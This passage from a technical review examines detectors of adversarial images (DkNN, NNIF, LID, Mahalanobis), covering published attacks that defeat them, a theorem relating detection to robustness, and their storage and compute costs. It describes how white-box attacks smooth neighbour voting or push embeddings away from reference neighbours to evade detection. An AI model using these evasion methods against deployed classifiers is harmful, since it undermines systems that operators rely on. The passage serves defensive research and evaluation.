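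Papernot and McDaniel found that the images that fooled DkNN were often ambiguous even to a person, or had changed so much that they showed the wrong digit. They counted this in DkNN's favour, since an attacker who has to draw a different digit hasn't found an adversarial example. They also questioned whether a limit on pixel changes is a good measure of what people notice.

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) presents an attack on DkNN that needs smaller changes to the input than Papernot and McDaniel's earlier attack. The attacker knows the network's weights, the training and calibration sets, and DkNN's settings, and uses a smooth approximation of the neighbour count so that the attack can follow a gradient. With a limit of 0.2 on the change to each pixel, the attack reduced DkNN's accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to 17.44%. The earlier attack had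 left it at 88.91% under the same limit, which made DkNN seem far more robust than it was.

Most of these images had low credibility, so DkNN could still flag them. But when Sitawarin and Wagner set a credibility threshold of 0.1, 28% of the attacks passed it, and accuracy on clean images fell to 91.15%, which is very low for MNIST. With the pixel limit at 0.3, DkNN classified no attacked image correctly and 43% of the attacks passed the threshold, so its system robust accuracy was about 57%. Sitawarin and Wagner did not design the attack to raise credibility, so one that did might get more images past the threshold.

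Sitawarin and Wagner improved their attack again the following year. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), the attack updates its choice of training images as it runs, which addresses the problem that had stopped the LID test. The attacker again knows the network, the training set and the defence in full. The table gives the average L2 change needed to cause a wrong answer on MNIST, over 100 images per model. For the two networks that don't use neighbours, they used the standard Carlini-Wagner attack.

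| Model | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | – | – | 1.40 |
| DkNN, last hidden layer only | 2.10 | 1.52 | – |
| DkNN, all layers | 1.99 | 1.75 | – |
| DkNN on an adversarially trained network | 2.68 | 2.46 | – |
| Adversarially trained network alone | – | – | 2.83 |

The single-layer version had looked much harder to fool than a plain network, but most of that advantage disappeared under the better 2020 attack. That attack succeeded on all 100 images for every model, while the older one had failed on 6% of the images for the single-layer version.

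Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) also attacked k-NN classifiers in *AdvKNN*. They trained a smooth approximation of the neighbour vote and reported higher success rates with smaller changes to the input than earlier attacks. Together, these papers show that the non-differentiable steps in neighbour voting offer little protection. NNIF has similar steps when it computes ranks and selects helpful examples, and an attacker might be able to smooth those too. But NNIF also uses an influence calculation that DkNN doesn't have, so the results for DkNN don't prove that NNIF would fail.

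### What a robust detector would imply

Another reason to be sceptical doesn't depend on any particular attack. As explained at the start, Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust up to distance ε could build a slow classifier robust up to ε/2. The proof adapts an idea from error-correcting codes, with clean images as the valid messages and the attacker's changes as the errors. If a code can always detect up to α errors, then α errors can't turn one valid message into another. A message with fewer than α/2 errors is therefore still closest to the original, so the receiver can correct it by picking the nearest valid message.

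Conversely, we can turn a classifier robust up to ε/2 into a detector robust up to ε. The detector flags an input if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label. This also needs a slow search, and the detector's accuracy on clean images may be no better than the classifier's accuracy under attack. So if we ignore computing time, building a detector robust up to ε is as hard as building a classifier robust up to ε/2.

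The theorem lets researchers judge a detector's results against those of robust classifiers, which they have tested more thoroughly, without first inventing an attack. LID's published results on MNIST implied that the system would handle at least 99% of images correctly under L2 changes of up to 4.2. A slow classifier could then reach 99% under changes of up to 2.1, but the best classifier Tramèr could find reached 72%. The Mahalanobis detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied that the system would handle at least 81% of images correctly under pixel changes of up to 20/255, but the best classifier reached 59% at half that limit.

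Most of these papers tested a few fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as if they covered every possible attack within the stated distance. One objection is that the papers never claimed that much. A detector that catches only certain attacks doesn't contradict the theorem, but its results can't support a claim of robustness to an attacker who is free to choose others.

Testing a detector against an attacker who knows about it can still overstate its robustness. Raghuram and colleagues ran such a test on their 2021 detector, and the results implied 56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size where the best known classifier managed 10%. On MNIST, their attacker could make changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Such an attacker could submit a picture of another digit, so a good result for the detector almost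 certainly means that the attack was poor.

Results with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem much better. One classifier provably classifies 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under pixel changes of up to 4/255. Under the theorem, a detector could reach 39% at 8/255, and the best guaranteed detector Tramèr cites reaches 37%. This agreement is some evidence that the factor of two describes what current methods can do.

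The theorem can't show that a particular claim is false, because a detector might be a breakthrough, or researchers might find a way to turn extra computation into robustness. The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance, so it doesn't cover attacks that place a visible patch on part of an image. It is hard to apply to NNIF's main results because an AUC alone doesn't give the error rates the comparison requires.

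### What defenders can say in reply

A detector can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it, as long as it makes the attack harder. In the 2020 tests, fooling DkNN took changes about 25% larger than fooling the plain network. Fooling it with high credibility took much larger changes, with an average L2 size of 3.39 for a credibility of at least 0.275 and 4.03 for the maximum credibility of 1. Changes of that size are plainly visible and include features of the wrong digit.

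Sitawarin and Wagner therefore thought that credibility might be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST, but warned that a better attack could prove them wrong. This conflicts less with their 2019 results than it seems to, because the images attacked with a pixel limit of 0.2 had an average L2 change of 3.48. By this measure they were also heavily altered, though the changes were spread thinly over the image. Whether a person would notice depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

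Having to make a larger change to an image hinders an attacker who needs to avoid notice, but needing more computing time matters much less. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Attackers can usually wait, and they need to succeed only once for each image.

Defenders can also combine a detector with adversarial training. On MNIST, running DkNN on an adversarially trained network raised the average change needed to fool it from 1.75 to 2.46. But the same network without DkNN needed a change of 2.83, so adding DkNN made it easier to fool, though accuracy on clean images rose from 96.5% to 97.7%. These figures count only wrong answers. A system that also flagged low-credibility images might do better than either method alone, but the experiment didn't test this.

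The most promising argument for these detectors may be that attackers often lack the training data. The detector-aware tests of NNIF and DkNN all gave the attacker the whole training set, which a company could reasonably keep secret. Athalye and colleagues think a realistic test should at least let the attacker query the network and know its design and training method, but they don't require that the attacker have the training data. Keeping the data secret would make it harder for an attacker to find the neighbours and influential examples that a detector checks. It would not have protected LID, because the attack that defeated LID never used the detector's reference data.

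### What counts as good evidence now

Researchers have known for years how to test a defence properly. Athalye and colleagues recommended that a paper should state exactly what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change an image, and then design an attack for the finished defence. A paper that uses several attacks should count an image as safe only if all of them fail on it, because averaging their success rates can hide that different attacks work on different images.

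Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that even robustness to small, bounded changes is still largely unsolved, and that many tests of defences lack rigour. They think robustness should be measured with strong attacks that are tailored to the defence and have full access to the model. Some newer detectors, including the one by Yun and colleagues, have been tested against attacks that take the detector into account, but Raghuram's example shows that the strength of the attack matters more than whether the test is called detector-aware.

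Image classifiers suit such tests because it is clear whether an attack has changed the label, and automated searches are good at finding the worst case. Rando and colleagues argue that language models are much harder to test, partly because text consists of separate words or characters and gradients are less useful for choosing between them. NNIF has had good results on film reviews and sentence pairs, but a failed attack on the text version would be even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on images.

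By these standards, the case for NNIF's robustness is incomplete. Cohen and colleagues said what their attacker knew and released their code, but they tried only one detector-aware attack and did not report accuracy at a stated limit on perturbation size. A convincing test would target the examples that NNIF actually checks, include the version that uses all layers, and use an attack that fools the undefended classifier nearly every time.

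## Why do memory and computation grow so fast with the training set?

The memory and computation these detectors use grow in proportion to the number of training examples, and each example requires a lot of both. Finding neighbours requires an embedding of every training example, usually a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Calculating influence requires a gradient for every training example, with one number for each of the network's parameters, often more than 20 million. Larger datasets also tend to come with larger networks, which increases the memory and computation per example. Searching one layer for neighbours is feasible even on ImageNet. Calculating influence is the main obstacle because, without shortcuts, checking a single input takes at least as much computation as one full pass through the data during training.

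### Storing the embeddings

A neighbour-based detector usually runs the training set through the network once and keeps the results, since repeating this for every input would be far slower. With N training examples, d numbers per embedding and the usual four bytes per number, it needs:

memory = N × d × 4 bytes

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a standard ResNet-34 embedding has 512 numbers, so storing the embeddings of the whole training set takes about 0.1 GB. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so storing them takes about 10.5 GB. That is too much for most phones, but an ordinary server can hold it. These totals, and any sizes and times below that are not credited to a paper, are rough calculations rather than published measurements.

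Early layers need much more space because they produce separate numbers for each part of the image. An early layer of ResNet-34 produces 65,536 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, or about 13 GB for the training set. A detector that stored the output of all 16 of the network's main blocks would need about 90 GB, while the images themselves take up only 0.15 GB. On ImageNet, a single early layer of ResNet-50 would take about 4 TB. DkNN in its original form stores every layer, so it would need storage on this scale for a large network.

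### Searching them

An exact search measures the distance from the input to every stored embedding. For N embeddings of dimension d, this takes about N × d multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition). For CIFAR-10 that is 26 million, about 2% of what ResNet-34 needs to classify the image. For ImageNet it is 2.6 billion, compared with about 4 billion for ResNet-50, so the search adds about two thirds to the arithmetic, which many operators could accept.

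Reading the stored embeddings can be slower than the arithmetic. The search has to read 10.5 GB of embeddings, while ResNet-50's parameters take up about 0.1 GB. At 100 GB per second, a typical speed for a server's main memory, reading the embeddings takes about a tenth of a second. A graphics card with fast memory could read them in under 10 milliseconds, and checking several inputs together would let them share a single read.

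The search takes much more computation when it covers many layers. For all 16 blocks of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, it takes about 23 billion multiply-adds, nearly 20 times as many as classifying the image.

Sitawarin and Wagner name scalability as one of the main drawbacks of k-NN, but add that approximate searches can help. They used an exact search because they needed the 75 nearest neighbours in the right order. NNIF's pseudocode sets k to the size of the whole training set, because a helpful example could rank anywhere from first to last. Finding that rank requires counting how many of the other training examples are closer. The distances to the helpful examples account for most of NNIF's performance, and computing them doesn't require a search once those examples are identified.

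### Why gradients cost so much more

Finding the helpful examples is the expensive part. If the detector stores a full gradient for each training example, the formula has the same form as before, but with the number of parameters p in place of d:

memory = N × p × 4 bytes

ResNet-34 has about 21.3 million parameters, so the gradient for one training image takes 85 MB. The gradients for the whole CIFAR-10 training set take about 4.3 TB, roughly 28,000 times the size of the images. The gradients for ResNet-50 on ImageNet take about 131 TB.

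The alternative is to store nothing and recompute the gradients for each input. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) points out that every new input then requires gradients for the entire training set, as well as the Hessian computations. Calculating a gradient takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying an image, because the network has to run forwards and then backwards through its layers. The table compares the memory and computation required.

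| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for one layer's embeddings | 0.1 GB | 10.5 GB |
| Memory for all training gradients | 4.3 TB | 131 TB |
| Multiply-adds to classify one image | 1.2 billion | 4 billion |
| Multiply-adds for one neighbour search | 26 million | 2.6 billion |
| Multiply-adds to recompute all training gradients | 180 trillion | 15 quadrillion |

On ImageNet, recomputing the gradients takes almost six million times as much arithmetic as the neighbour search. A processor that sustains 25 trillion multiply-adds per second would need about 7 seconds per input to recompute them on CIFAR-10 and 10 minutes on ImageNet.

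Checking one image takes the same work as one pass through the data during training. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks for 200 passes, so checking 200 images one at a time would take about as much computation as training the network did. A researcher with thousands of images can reduce the computation by calculating each training gradient once and reusing it for every image. A deployed detector can do this less often, because its inputs arrive separately and each needs a prompt answer.

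Storing the gradients avoids recomputing them, but the detector still has to read them. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB per second, so reading all the gradients would take about 10 minutes for CIFAR-10 and more than 5 hours for ImageNet. Compressing each gradient to a shorter list of numbers reduces this delay, but *LoRIF* (Li, Le and Xu, 2026) found that loading these lists still accounted for most of the time per query in the methods it examined. Longer lists give better influence estimates but take up more space and are slower to load.

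The problem is worse for language models. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient for a single training document would take up 32 GB. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calls it infeasible to compute and store a full gradient for every document at that scale, so it uses a compressed form. *FastIF* (2020) instead calculates influence only for the training examples nearest to the input.

A developer could also halve the storage by using two bytes per number instead of four, but some influence scores are already too small to use. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that on CIFAR-10, more than 30% of the test images had an influence score of zero for every training example. NNIF would have no basis for choosing the most helpful examples for such an image. The network was probably so sure of its answer that the gradient almost vanished. If so,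 the problem would affect many ordinary clean images.

### Adding the inverse Hessian

The influence formula also needs the inverse of the Hessian, which has p rows and p columns. For ResNet-34, storing this matrix would take 1.8 million GB. According to Koh and Liang, building and inverting it takes a number of operations proportional to Np² + p³. The p³ part alone is about 10²² operations, which would take 12 years on the processor above, so nobody calculates influence this way for a network of this size.

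Koh and Liang's method avoids building the matrix. It has three steps.

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the input.
2. Find the product of the inverse Hessian and this gradient by successive approximation. Each round multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which a computer can do without writing the matrix down.
3. Multiply the result by each training gradient in turn to get the influence scores.

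Because the Hessian is symmetric, the method can multiply its inverse by the input's gradient once instead of by every training gradient separately. For CIFAR-10, this takes one such multiplication per input instead of 50,000.

The second step can still be slow. One standard solver, conjugate gradients, goes through the entire training set in every round, which takes time proportional to Np. Bae and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck. Koh and Liang's faster version samples training examples at random, takes t steps, repeats the process r times and averages the results. Scoring every training example then takes time proportional to Np + rtp, where Np is for the training gradients and rtp is for the solver. Koh and Liang got accurate results when r × t was roughly proportional to N. Both terms then grow with the training set, and the solver adds at least as much work as another pass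 through the data.

A defender could instead compute the product of the inverse Hessian and each training gradient in advance, since it doesn't depend on the input, and store the results. CIFAR-10 would require 50,000 of these products. If each one takes as much computation as a single pass through the data, computing them all takes as much as training the network 250 times. The stored products take up 4.3 TB, the same as the gradients, and the detector still has to read them for every input.

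### What NNIF actually computed

Cohen and colleagues say the time needed to fit NNIF is proportional to the number of training images times the number of validation images, because fitting requires the influence of every training image on each validation image. After fitting, the time needed to check one input is proportional to the size of the training set. If a developer doubled both sets, fitting would take four times as long and each check twice as long.

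On CIFAR-10, fitting the detector to one attack required up to about 92 million influence scores, one for each pairing of 1,870 clean and attacked validation images with 49,000 training images. Testing it on about 18,400 clean and attacked images would have required another 900 million. Cohen and colleagues reduced this to 184 million by scoring only 10,000 training images per test image.

Cohen and colleagues used the smaller sample only for testing, so the detector was trained on lists drawn from the full training set and tested on lists drawn from a random fifth of it. The 50 most helpful examples in the sample would be spread across roughly the 250 most helpful in the full set, so on average they should be less helpful than the full set's top 50, and they are probably further from the input. Cohen and colleagues call the sample a coarse approximation, but note that NNIF still beat the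 earlier detectors with it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce the computation. But they don't report results with the full set at test time, so the sample may have made detection worse or even slightly better.

The NNIF paper says that the method needs a significant improvement in computation time before it can be deployed, especially in systems that have to respond quickly. Abusnaina and colleagues also criticise its speed, because NNIF calculates influence over the entire training set at inference time. Neither paper gives a time per image for NNIF.

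### How large is a reference set compared with the network?

A detector's storage in gigabytes is hard to judge without knowing the size of the network it protects, so Yun and colleagues compared the number of values in a reference set with the number of parameters in four small networks. They assumed embeddings of 1,024 numbers and also considered detectors that store an adjacency matrix, which has an entry for every pair of stored examples recording whether the two are linked. The table shows how many times larger the stored data would be than each network.

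| Stored examples | Adjacency matrix | MobileNet | ShuffleNet | ResNet-110 | RepVGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 1.26 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | No | 6.28 | 3.78 | 2.96 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | No | 50.21 | 30.20 | 23.67 | 5.15 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 2.48 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | Yes | 36.92 | 22.21 | 17.40 | 3.79 |
| 40,000 | Yes | 2,011.52 | 1,210.05 | 948.14 | 206.25 |

The matrix grows with the square of the number of examples. Going from 5,000 to 40,000 examples makes the set of embeddings 8 times larger and the matrix 64 times larger. At 40,000 examples, the matrix has 1.6 billion entries, while the embeddings contain 41 million numbers.

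In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the same paper by Yun and colleagues gives a much lower figure for the Latent Neighborhood Graph, the main graph-based detector in this family. This detector has 8.33 million parameters, or 4.81 times as many as ResNet-110. The 948 and the 4.81 measure different things, because the 948 is for a detector that stores links between all pairs of 40,000 examples. The Latent Neighborhood Graph instead builds a small graph for each input, with at most 31 nodes including the input, so its matrix has fewer than 1,000 entries and the detector can discard it afterwards. The 8.33 million parameters are probably those of the neural network that classifies the graph.

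Even the figure of 23.67 is higher than ResNet-110 would need in practice. Abusnaina and colleagues used 40,000 reference images only for ImageNet, with DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 has about 8 million parameters, close to RepVGG's count, so the reference set is about five times the network's size. They used ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, with a reference set of 5,000 images. ResNet-110's last hidden layer also has only 64 numbers, not 1,024. With an attacked copy of each image, the CIFAR-10 reference set would contain 640,000 numbers, a little over a third of ResNet-110's size.

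The table is therefore mainly a warning about designs that link every pair of examples, or that combine a large reference set with a very small network. Storing one layer of embeddings remains feasible, which is consistent with the memory formula.

### Delay

The amount of arithmetic does not reliably predict how long a user has to wait. Yun and colleagues estimate that the Latent Neighborhood Graph needs 0.286 billion operations per image, which a modern graphics card could finish in less than a millisecond. But the method took about 1.5 seconds per image, probably because the count leaves out steps such as building the graph and moving data.

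Whether a delay matters depends on the use. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so even 1.5 seconds is far too long. Someone reviewing a day's uploads overnight could wait much longer. But an attacker could also overwhelm a slow detector with a flood of harmless images, because sending an image takes almost no computation, while recomputing the gradients to check it takes as much as a pass of training.

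### Rebuilding after retraining

Embeddings and gradients both depend on the network's parameters, so retraining the network makes the stored values out of date. Recomputing the embeddings takes only about a third of the computation of one training pass. Recomputing the gradients takes as much as a full pass, and the Hessian calculations add to that.

Each time a company updates its classifier, NNIF also needs new attacked images and a new logistic regression, because the old regression learned which distances were normal in the old network. For the CIFAR-10 detector, this means computing another 92 million influence scores for each attack.

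Detectors that store no training data still need some data for calibration. Yun and colleagues note that their detector, which examines only the network's layers, needs fresh clean data whenever the classifier, the image processing or the kind of input changes. Under severe changes in the input, its old threshold could flag too many clean images. Recalibrating brought the false positive rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%, close to the 5% target. But setting a threshold requires only a sample of clean images, not a new calculation over the whole training set.

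### Keeping the data where the detector runs

A trained network can normally run without its training data, but a detector that searches the training set or recomputes its gradients needs that data, or something derived from it, wherever it runs. This may be no problem for a classifier on a company's own server. But if the classifier is installed in hospitals or on customers' phones, the company could have to send patient scans to every site, or distribute photographs whose licence allows training but not copying. If someone later withdraws permission to use their picture, the company has to remove it from every copy of the reference set.

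Storing only embeddings or gradients helps, but they may still reveal something about the images they were computed from. Some developers can't build the reference set at all, because they downloaded a network whose training data the publisher never released.

Distributing the data also makes it harder to keep the training set secret. Someone who breaks into a device that runs the detector could use the stored examples to work out which neighbours an attacked image needs to evade detection.

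## Can the neighbour search be made cheap without losing the signal?

A detector can search about a million stored embeddings for an input's neighbours in under a millisecond if a few of the neighbours it returns can be wrong. It can also compress each embedding more than a hundredfold, or replace the whole reference set with one average per class. How much these shortcuts weaken detection is less clear, because tests of fast search usually measure how many true neighbours it returns, not how many attacks a detector then catches. NNIF benefits less than the other detectors because it uses the exact ranks of influential examples.

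### Searching without comparing everything

Approximate nearest-neighbour search returns most of the true neighbours without comparing the input with every stored embedding. The usual measure of its accuracy is recall, the share of the k returned examples that are among the true k nearest.

DkNN uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts embeddings into buckets so that similar ones tend to share a bucket. Papernot and McDaniel chose it because the first layers of their networks produce tens of thousands of numbers per image. A simple version draws random planes through the origin and puts two embeddings in the same bucket if they are on the same side of every plane. Two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180. With 16 planes, embeddings 10 degrees apart share a bucket 40% of the time, and embeddings 60 degrees apart only 0.15%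 of the time. With ten independent sets of planes, the chances of sharing at least one bucket rise to 99% and 1.5%. The detector then compares the input only with examples that share a bucket with it.

Papernot and McDaniel used a more refined form of hashing that adapts to the data. With it, DkNN was still about as accurate as the plain network on clean images, so any neighbours the search missed did little harm to accuracy on those images.

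A graph index instead stores links between nearby embeddings, and a search follows these links towards the input. In HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a widely used design, the top level holds a few widely spaced embeddings, each lower level holds more, and the bottom level holds all of them. An HNSW search has four steps.

1. Start from a fixed embedding on the top level.
2. Move to the linked embedding closest to the input, and repeat until no link leads any closer.
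3. Drop to the next level and continue from the same embedding.
4. On the bottom level, keep a list of the best candidates and follow their links until the list stops improving.

A longer list gives higher recall but takes more time. With 32 links per example at four bytes each, HNSW would add about 164 MB to the 10.5 GB of memory that the ImageNet embeddings take up.

Product quantisation does save memory. Suppose we cut each ResNet-50 embedding of 2,048 numbers into 64 pieces of 32 numbers. For each of the 64 positions, we find 256 typical patterns in the training data and replace the piece with the index of the most similar pattern, which fits in one byte. Each embedding then takes 64 bytes instead of 8,192, so the 10.5 GB shrinks to about 82 MB, plus 2 MB for the patterns. To search, the detector measures the distance from each piece of the input's embedding to each pattern for that position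 once. It can then estimate the distance to any stored example by adding 64 of these values.

The estimated distances contain errors because each pattern only resembles the piece of the embedding it replaces. These errors probably matter more for LID, which depends on the ratios between distances, than for DkNN, which only counts the neighbours' labels. A detector can correct them by keeping the full embeddings on disk and recomputing the distances for the closest few hundred candidates.

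### Current speed and recall

*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 implementations of approximate search on finding the 100 nearest neighbours with a single processor core. On 769,382 embeddings of news articles, each with 1,024 numbers, the fastest method handled about 4,000 searches per second, or 0.25 milliseconds per search, at an average recall of 90%. An exact search would have to read all 3.2 GB of embeddings, which takes about 32 milliseconds at 100 GB per second. In a separate test on a graphics card, the best method handled about 100,000 searches per second in batches of 1,000.

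At 95% average recall, the fastest method on every dataset with ordinary queries was a graph index that also compressed the embeddings. Hashing, which DkNN uses, was much slower than graphs, although some versions can guarantee a certain probability of finding the true neighbours. Clustering was also fast. It groups the embeddings in advance and searches only the groups closest to the input.

The developer has to rebuild the index whenever the classifier changes. The table shows how long this took on one core, with settings chosen for the fastest search at 95% recall. Each ImageNet embedding has 512 numbers, and each iNaturalist embedding, made from a photograph of a plant or animal, has 2,048.

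| Index | Type | ImageNet, 1.28 million images | iNaturalist, 499,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF-PQ | Clusters with product quantisation | 35 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Glass | Compressed HNSW | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| hnswlib | HNSW | 27 minutes | 34 minutes |
| NGT-QG | Compressed graph | 65 minutes | 133 minutes |

These times are short compared with training a large network. The search speeds apply less well to a detector that needs many more than 100 neighbours. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, DkNN worked best with about 4,900 neighbours, a tenth of the training set, so an index could skip much less of the data.

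### Do the errors fall on attacked inputs?

*ANN Search* (2026) notes that researchers judge these indexes almost entirely by recall and speed. The recall figure is usually an average, which can hide poor results on particular inputs. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes to an average recall of 99%, but between 5.0% and 19.2% of ordinary queries fell below that level. When the queries came from a different distribution from the stored data, such as text used to search for images, between 51.4% and 99.6% fell below it.

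Recall below 99% may mean missing only two neighbours out of 100, which would hardly change a count of labels. But the search can miss many more for some queries. Jääsaari and colleagues set each index to an average recall of at least 90% and looked at the 100 hardest queries in two datasets. Glass found 81% and 83% of the true neighbours for these queries, and the clustering method LoRANN found 73% and 77%. Both found nearly all the true neighbours for the easiest queries.

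A query is hard for approximate search when its nearest neighbours are not much closer than the average stored example. Attacked inputs may often be hard, since LID detects them by a related property, which is that their neighbours are all about equally far away. If so, approximate search would make most of its mistakes on the inputs the detector is meant to catch. But an attack that pushes an image deep into the wrong class might produce an easy query.

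If the search makes more mistakes on attacked inputs, they won't necessarily be harder to detect. When it misses a true neighbour, it returns one further away, which makes the input look slightly more suspicious to a detector that uses distances. The greater risk may be false alarms, because the search is also more likely to miss the neighbours of unusual clean images. The effect on DkNN depends on whether the substitutes have different labels from the neighbours they replace.

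The measurements above come from searches with ordinary queries rather than attacked images, so they support the concern only indirectly. A developer could test the concern by running exact and approximate search on the same clean and attacked images and comparing the detector's AUC under each.

An attacker who knows the index could also look for images that it handles badly. Loh and Lee's PQR-Search offers some protection by limiting the chance that recall falls below a target on any single query. It applies a random rotation to the embeddings, uses short codes to rule out most of them, and computes exact distances for the rest. It took about 2.5 times as long per query as HNSW tuned to 99% average recall. But the guarantee holds only if the queries don't depend on the random rotation, so the operator has to keep the rotation secret.

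### Why NNIF benefits less

An approximate search returns only the nearest neighbours, perhaps 100 of them, so NNIF can't use it to distinguish a helpful example ranked 5,000th from one ranked 20,000th.

Measuring the distances to the M most helpful examples takes only M lookups. With M at 50 and 512 numbers per embedding, this requires 25,600 multiply-adds, about a thousandth of the number in an exact search on CIFAR-10. Both counts double if NNIF also uses the harmful examples.

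The ablation by Cohen and colleagues suggests that a developer could drop the ranks with little loss on CIFAR-10, where doing so lowered the AUC by about one point at most. But on CIFAR-100, removing the ranks from the version used in the detector-aware test lowered its accuracy against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack by 11 points. This may be because ranks adjust for how crowded a region is. A distance that is normal in a sparse region may be suspicious in a dense one.

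NNIF could also estimate the ranks from a random sample of training images. If 30 out of 1,000 sampled images are closer to the input than a helpful example is, that example ranks about 3% of the way down the list. This estimate is too coarse for examples near the top, but an approximate search could find those ranks. Neither change would speed up the influence scores, which take more computation than any other step.

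### Searching billions of web images

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, showed that approximate search works with reference sets of up to 50 billion images, far more than any of these detectors needs. Their method replaces the network's classification but never flags an input, so it is a defence rather than a detector.

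Like LID, the method assumes that an attack moves an image off the surface of natural images. It also assumes that the image's nearest natural neighbours still show roughly the right thing. It finds the 50 stored images whose embeddings are closest to the input's and averages the network's predictions for them, ignoring the network's prediction for the input itself. The system computes predictions for all stored images in advance, so it only has to look them up.

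The best version of the average gives more weight to neighbours that the network classifies confidently. If s₁ is a neighbour's highest class probability and s₂ to s₂₁ are the next 20, its weight is the sum of (s₁ − s_m)³ for m = 2 to 21. A neighbour that fits no class well therefore gets little weight.

Dubey and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures with PGD, limiting the L2 norm of the change to 6% of the image's L2 norm. The table shows the share of images that were classified correctly. In the third column, the attacker used the weights of the network under attack, a ResNet-50, but ignored the defence. In the last column, the attacker made the images with a different network, a ResNet-18.

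| Reference set | Clean images | Attack on the same network | Attack on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| Flickr photographs, 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Web images with relevant hashtags, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Random web images, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

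Each doubling of the database added a roughly constant number of percentage points. Relevant images, those with hashtags that matched ImageNet classes, beat the same number of random images by 1 to 4 points. The set of 50 billion images did worse than the relevant billion partly because its images were less relevant, and perhaps also because its embeddings were more heavily compressed.

The defence offered only limited robustness when the attacker knew about it and could search the same database. The attacker found the image's neighbours and changed the image to move its embedding away from theirs. In other tests, the attacker and defender each had a database of 500 million images, and accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap between the databases grew. The defence still helped when the overlap was small, and Dubey and colleagues argue that few attackers could collect the same hundreds of millions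 of images. But the attacks in their paper ran for only ten steps, so a stronger attack might succeed with less overlap.

A developer could turn this defence into a detector by flagging inputs for which the neighbours' answer differs from the network's. This would probably cause many false alarms, because the defence was less accurate than the network on clean images. With the relevant billion images, its accuracy was 8 points lower, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8% of clean images. With the ImageNet training set, they must have disagreed on at least 29%.

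### Keeping fewer examples

The simplest way to save both memory and time is to keep a random subset of the training data. If a detector keeps one image in 50, the nearest remaining image will typically be around the 50th nearest in the full set. If the data has dimension m, in the sense that LID uses, the distance to the nearest image grows by a factor of 50^(1/m). That is about 7 in two dimensions but only 1.2 in twenty, so heavy sampling can have little effect on distances in high-dimensional data. The developer also has to train the detector with a subset of the same size, so that the distances in training match those in use.

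LID uses the smallest samples, searching for neighbours within random batches of 100 images. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unstable with so few examples, but found that the logistic regression more than compensated for the instability. A small sample can work if the estimates for clean and attacked inputs differ by more than the noise that sampling adds.

Methods that count neighbours' labels need more examples. A random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images contains about one per class, so most of a clean image's 75 nearest neighbours would have the wrong label. Dubey and colleagues' results also suggest that label predictions keep improving as the reference set grows.

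A developer could choose representative examples, called prototypes, instead of sampling at random. One way is to group each class into clusters and keep the image nearest to the centre of each. Prototypes cover the data with fewer examples, but LID's formula assumes that the examples follow the distribution of the training data, which prototypes no longer do. Choosing prototypes may also remove the only examples of a rare kind of image, and clean images of that kind would then look isolated.

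### Replacing the examples with a summary

The Mahalanobis detector, one of the methods in the NNIF comparison, stores no examples at all. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise each class by the mean of its training embeddings, μ_c. They also compute one covariance matrix, S, which describes how embeddings spread around the mean of their own class:

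S = (1/N) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − μ)(f(xᵢ) − μ)ᵀ

Here f(xᵢ) is the embedding of training image i, μ is the mean of that image's class, and the sum covers all N training images. The score of a new input x is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for the normal spread in each direction. A low score is suspicious. For example, suppose each embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the mean in the first direction scores −2²/4 = −1. An input 2 units away in the second direction scores −2²/0.25 = −16, because clean images rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction.

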